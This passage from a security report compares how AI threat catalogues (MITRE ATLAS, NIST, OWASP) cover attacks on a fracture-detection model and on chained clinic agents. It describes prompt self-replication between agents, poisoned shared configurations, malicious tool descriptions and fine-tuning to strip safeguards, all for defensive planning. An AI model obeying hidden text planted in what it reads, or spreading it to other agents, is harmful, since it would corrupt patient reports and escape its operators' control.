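Some details are also wrong. In one logged decision, GPT-4o's output confirms that a category exists in ATLAS under the identifier "IMP-T1645", but ATLAS identifiers begin with "AML". The paper gives three different descriptions of the flaw in that decision, CVE-2024-3099: a problem with duplicate model names, a web request flaw and a synonym-swapping attack. A team that uses a language model to fill in its own table should expect similar errors.

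### Attacks without an ATLAS entry

Kiribuchi and colleagues give a better list of gaps. In June 2025, they found five attacks that they could not match to ATLAS. None of the five has its own entry in the 2026.07 edition, though some descriptions now partly cover them.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Nearest text in ATLAS 2026.07 | NIST identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out an unknown fact about a person in the training data | AML.T0024.001 mentions reconstructing sensitive features | NISTAML.032 |
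| Property inference | Learns a general fact about the training data, such as the share of X-rays from one hospital | AML.T0024.000 mentions "global characteristics" of the data | NISTAML.034 |
| Prompt stealing | Reconstructs a user's prompt from the model's output | AML.T0056 covers only system prompts | NISTAML.038 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further to remove its safeguards | AML.T0054 and AML.T0018.000 both describe it | None |
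| Rowhammer | Reads computer memory so rapidly that neighbouring bits change | None | NISTAML.031 |

Adversarial fine-tuning is no longer much of a gap, since a team can use one of the two existing entries. For the other gaps, the NIST identifiers that Kiribuchi and colleagues matched, shown in the last column, are a reasonable substitute. The match for Rowhammer is poor because NISTAML.031 is model extraction, and the bits Rowhammer changes can also damage a model. Rowhammer is mainly a concern when strangers' programs run on the same physical machine, so the fracture company should ask its cloud supplier about it.

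Gaps also appear between catalogues. Ogbanufe and Agrawal compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's list for language-model applications and found substantial but uneven agreement. Some OWASP categories seldom appear in the cases, and some weaknesses are specific to one kind of input. OWASP's list also omits attackers' preparation, such as training a substitute model on their own computers. That omission is reasonable because such preparation is not a flaw in the application, but it is a reason to keep a column for techniques beside the one for weaknesses.

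### What defenders still lack

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose contributors include staff from Google, Cisco, IBM and Anthropic. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), which reviews NIST, MITRE and OWASP material, focuses more on what defenders can do about the attacks these frameworks list than on attacks they omit. According to CoSAI, organisations that follow NIST's AI guidance understand their risks but often struggle to reduce them. CoSAI praises OWASP's language-model list as immediately usable, but finds it too narrow and poorly connected to how companies manage other risks.

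Some of ATLAS's mitigations date from 2023, so CoSAI's further claim that it lacks defensive countermeasures was an overstatement even in July 2025. A fairer complaint is that the mitigations are too general. For instance, the advice to return less information comes with no guidance on how much to withhold and no estimate of how much longer an extraction would then take.

CoSAI also notes that the same model can give different answers depending on its temperature (a setting for randomness), the random seed and the earlier conversation. For every test in the table, the team should save all three along with the model's version, because the result may otherwise be impossible to reproduce.

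The review is most useful on what to do after an attack. When malware infects a computer, staff can disconnect the machine and restore a clean copy. After an attack on a model, they also have to find out which decisions the attack influenced and check the model's behaviour for some time before trusting it again. CoSAI recommends restricting access to the model quickly, adding emergency filters to its outputs and keeping the prompts and answers as evidence. A threat table normally leaves out these steps. The fracture company could add a column for how it would identify affected patients. Filling it in would soon show whether the company records the model version behind each report.

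The review is based on its contributors' experience and some well-known incidents, not measurements of how defenders perform. It also predates most of ATLAS's material on agents.

### Attacks that spread between agents

Suppose the clinics have AI agents that read the fracture company's reports and pass summaries to other agents. An attacker's letter could include an instruction for the assistant to copy the hidden text into its report, where the next agent would read it and do the same. ATLAS calls this LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061) and rates it Demonstrated.

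An attack can also reach several agents through a shared configuration file that the attacker has changed (AML.T0081) or a shared chat thread that contains hostile instructions (AML.T0080.001). A malicious tool can change how an agent uses another, trusted tool, because the agent reads the descriptions of both (AML.T0110.000). Chang and colleagues gave ATLAS a "No" for coverage of tools and multiple agents in December 2025, but MITRE had added techniques for agents that September.

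The bigger problem is the table itself. Each row describes one component and has one score, so it can't show how far an attack would travel. A simple calculation can. If each compromised agent sends its output to five others, and each of those has a 10% chance of obeying the hidden text, one compromised agent leads to 0.5 more on average. The attack dies out after reaching about two agents in total:

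1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

If each recipient has a 30% chance of being compromised, a compromised agent that sends its output to five others compromises 1.5 of them on average, and the attack reaches about 21 agents after five rounds. Cutting the number of recipients to three lowers the average to 0.9, and the attack dies out after about ten agents. These figures assume a large network of equally vulnerable agents, but they show why limiting who receives an agent's output (AC-4) can matter more than slightly improving a filter.

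A team can measure the spread safely in a test system by sending in a letter that asks each model to repeat a harmless code word, then counting how many agents' outputs contain it. The fracture company can't test the clinics' agents without permission, and its inventory won't include them. It can at least list who reads its reports and ask whether any of the readers are machines.

### Failures without an attacker

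ATT&CK and ATLAS describe what attackers do, so they cover a false output only when someone exploits it. For example, programming assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can look for names that models tend to invent (AML.T0062) and publish a malicious package under one of them (AML.T0060). If no attacker is involved, only OWASP's Misinformation entry fits the false recommendation.

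Drift is even harder to classify. Suppose a clinic buys a new X-ray machine whose images are slightly sharper than those in the training data, and the fracture model starts to miss more breaks. ATLAS has an entry for attackers who degrade a model's performance over time (AML.T0031), but none for a decline caused by a routine equipment change.

The company could have radiologists check 200 X-rays with known fractures every month. If the model normally misses 5%, the company would expect about ten misses, or 16 if drift raises the rate to 8%. An alarm set at 16 misses would go off by chance in about 4% of normal months, but it would catch this drift only slightly more than half the time in any one month. Checking more X-rays or combining several months would help. Separating the results by clinic would also help, because the new machine affects only one clinic.

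The same alarm could go off because somebody had poisoned the training data. The radiologists would see extra misses in both cases and could not determine the cause from the number alone.

### One framework or two

That overlap is the best argument for widening the security frameworks to include accidents. The people who first notice a problem see wrong answers without knowing the cause, and patients are harmed whether the cause is an attack or an accident. Unreliable outputs made up 27% of the incidents in Huwyler's test, so a table that covers only attacks leaves out a large share of recorded harm. Chang and colleagues already put harmful content and attacks in one framework. CoSAI advises having security contacts who can tell prompt injection from drift, which is easier if the same people receive reports of both.

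CoSAI nevertheless limits its own work to security. It calls bias, safety, hallucinations and misinformation important but leaves them to others. Besides saving effort, this makes sense because error rates mean different things when somebody is trying to cause the errors. If the fracture model is wrong on 1% of ordinary X-rays, a clinic can expect about one error in every hundred patients. But an attacker who learns which images cause errors can send only those. An accuracy test is therefore good evidence about accidental errors but poor evidence about attacks. CVSS, by contrast, is suited only to attacks.

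It is probably better to share only the work that doesn't depend on the cause. One inventory, one set of monitoring data and one incident queue can serve both purposes, but scores and controls should stay separate, with each row marked "attacker", "no attacker" or "unknown".

When the fracture company's monthly alarm goes off, it should save the evidence, warn the clinics and have radiologists check more of the results, whatever the cause. But the repair depends on the cause. If the cause is drift, the company should retrain the model on recent images, since an older version would probably do no better with the new machine. If the cause is poisoning, the recent images may be the problem, so the company should go back to a version from before the attack.
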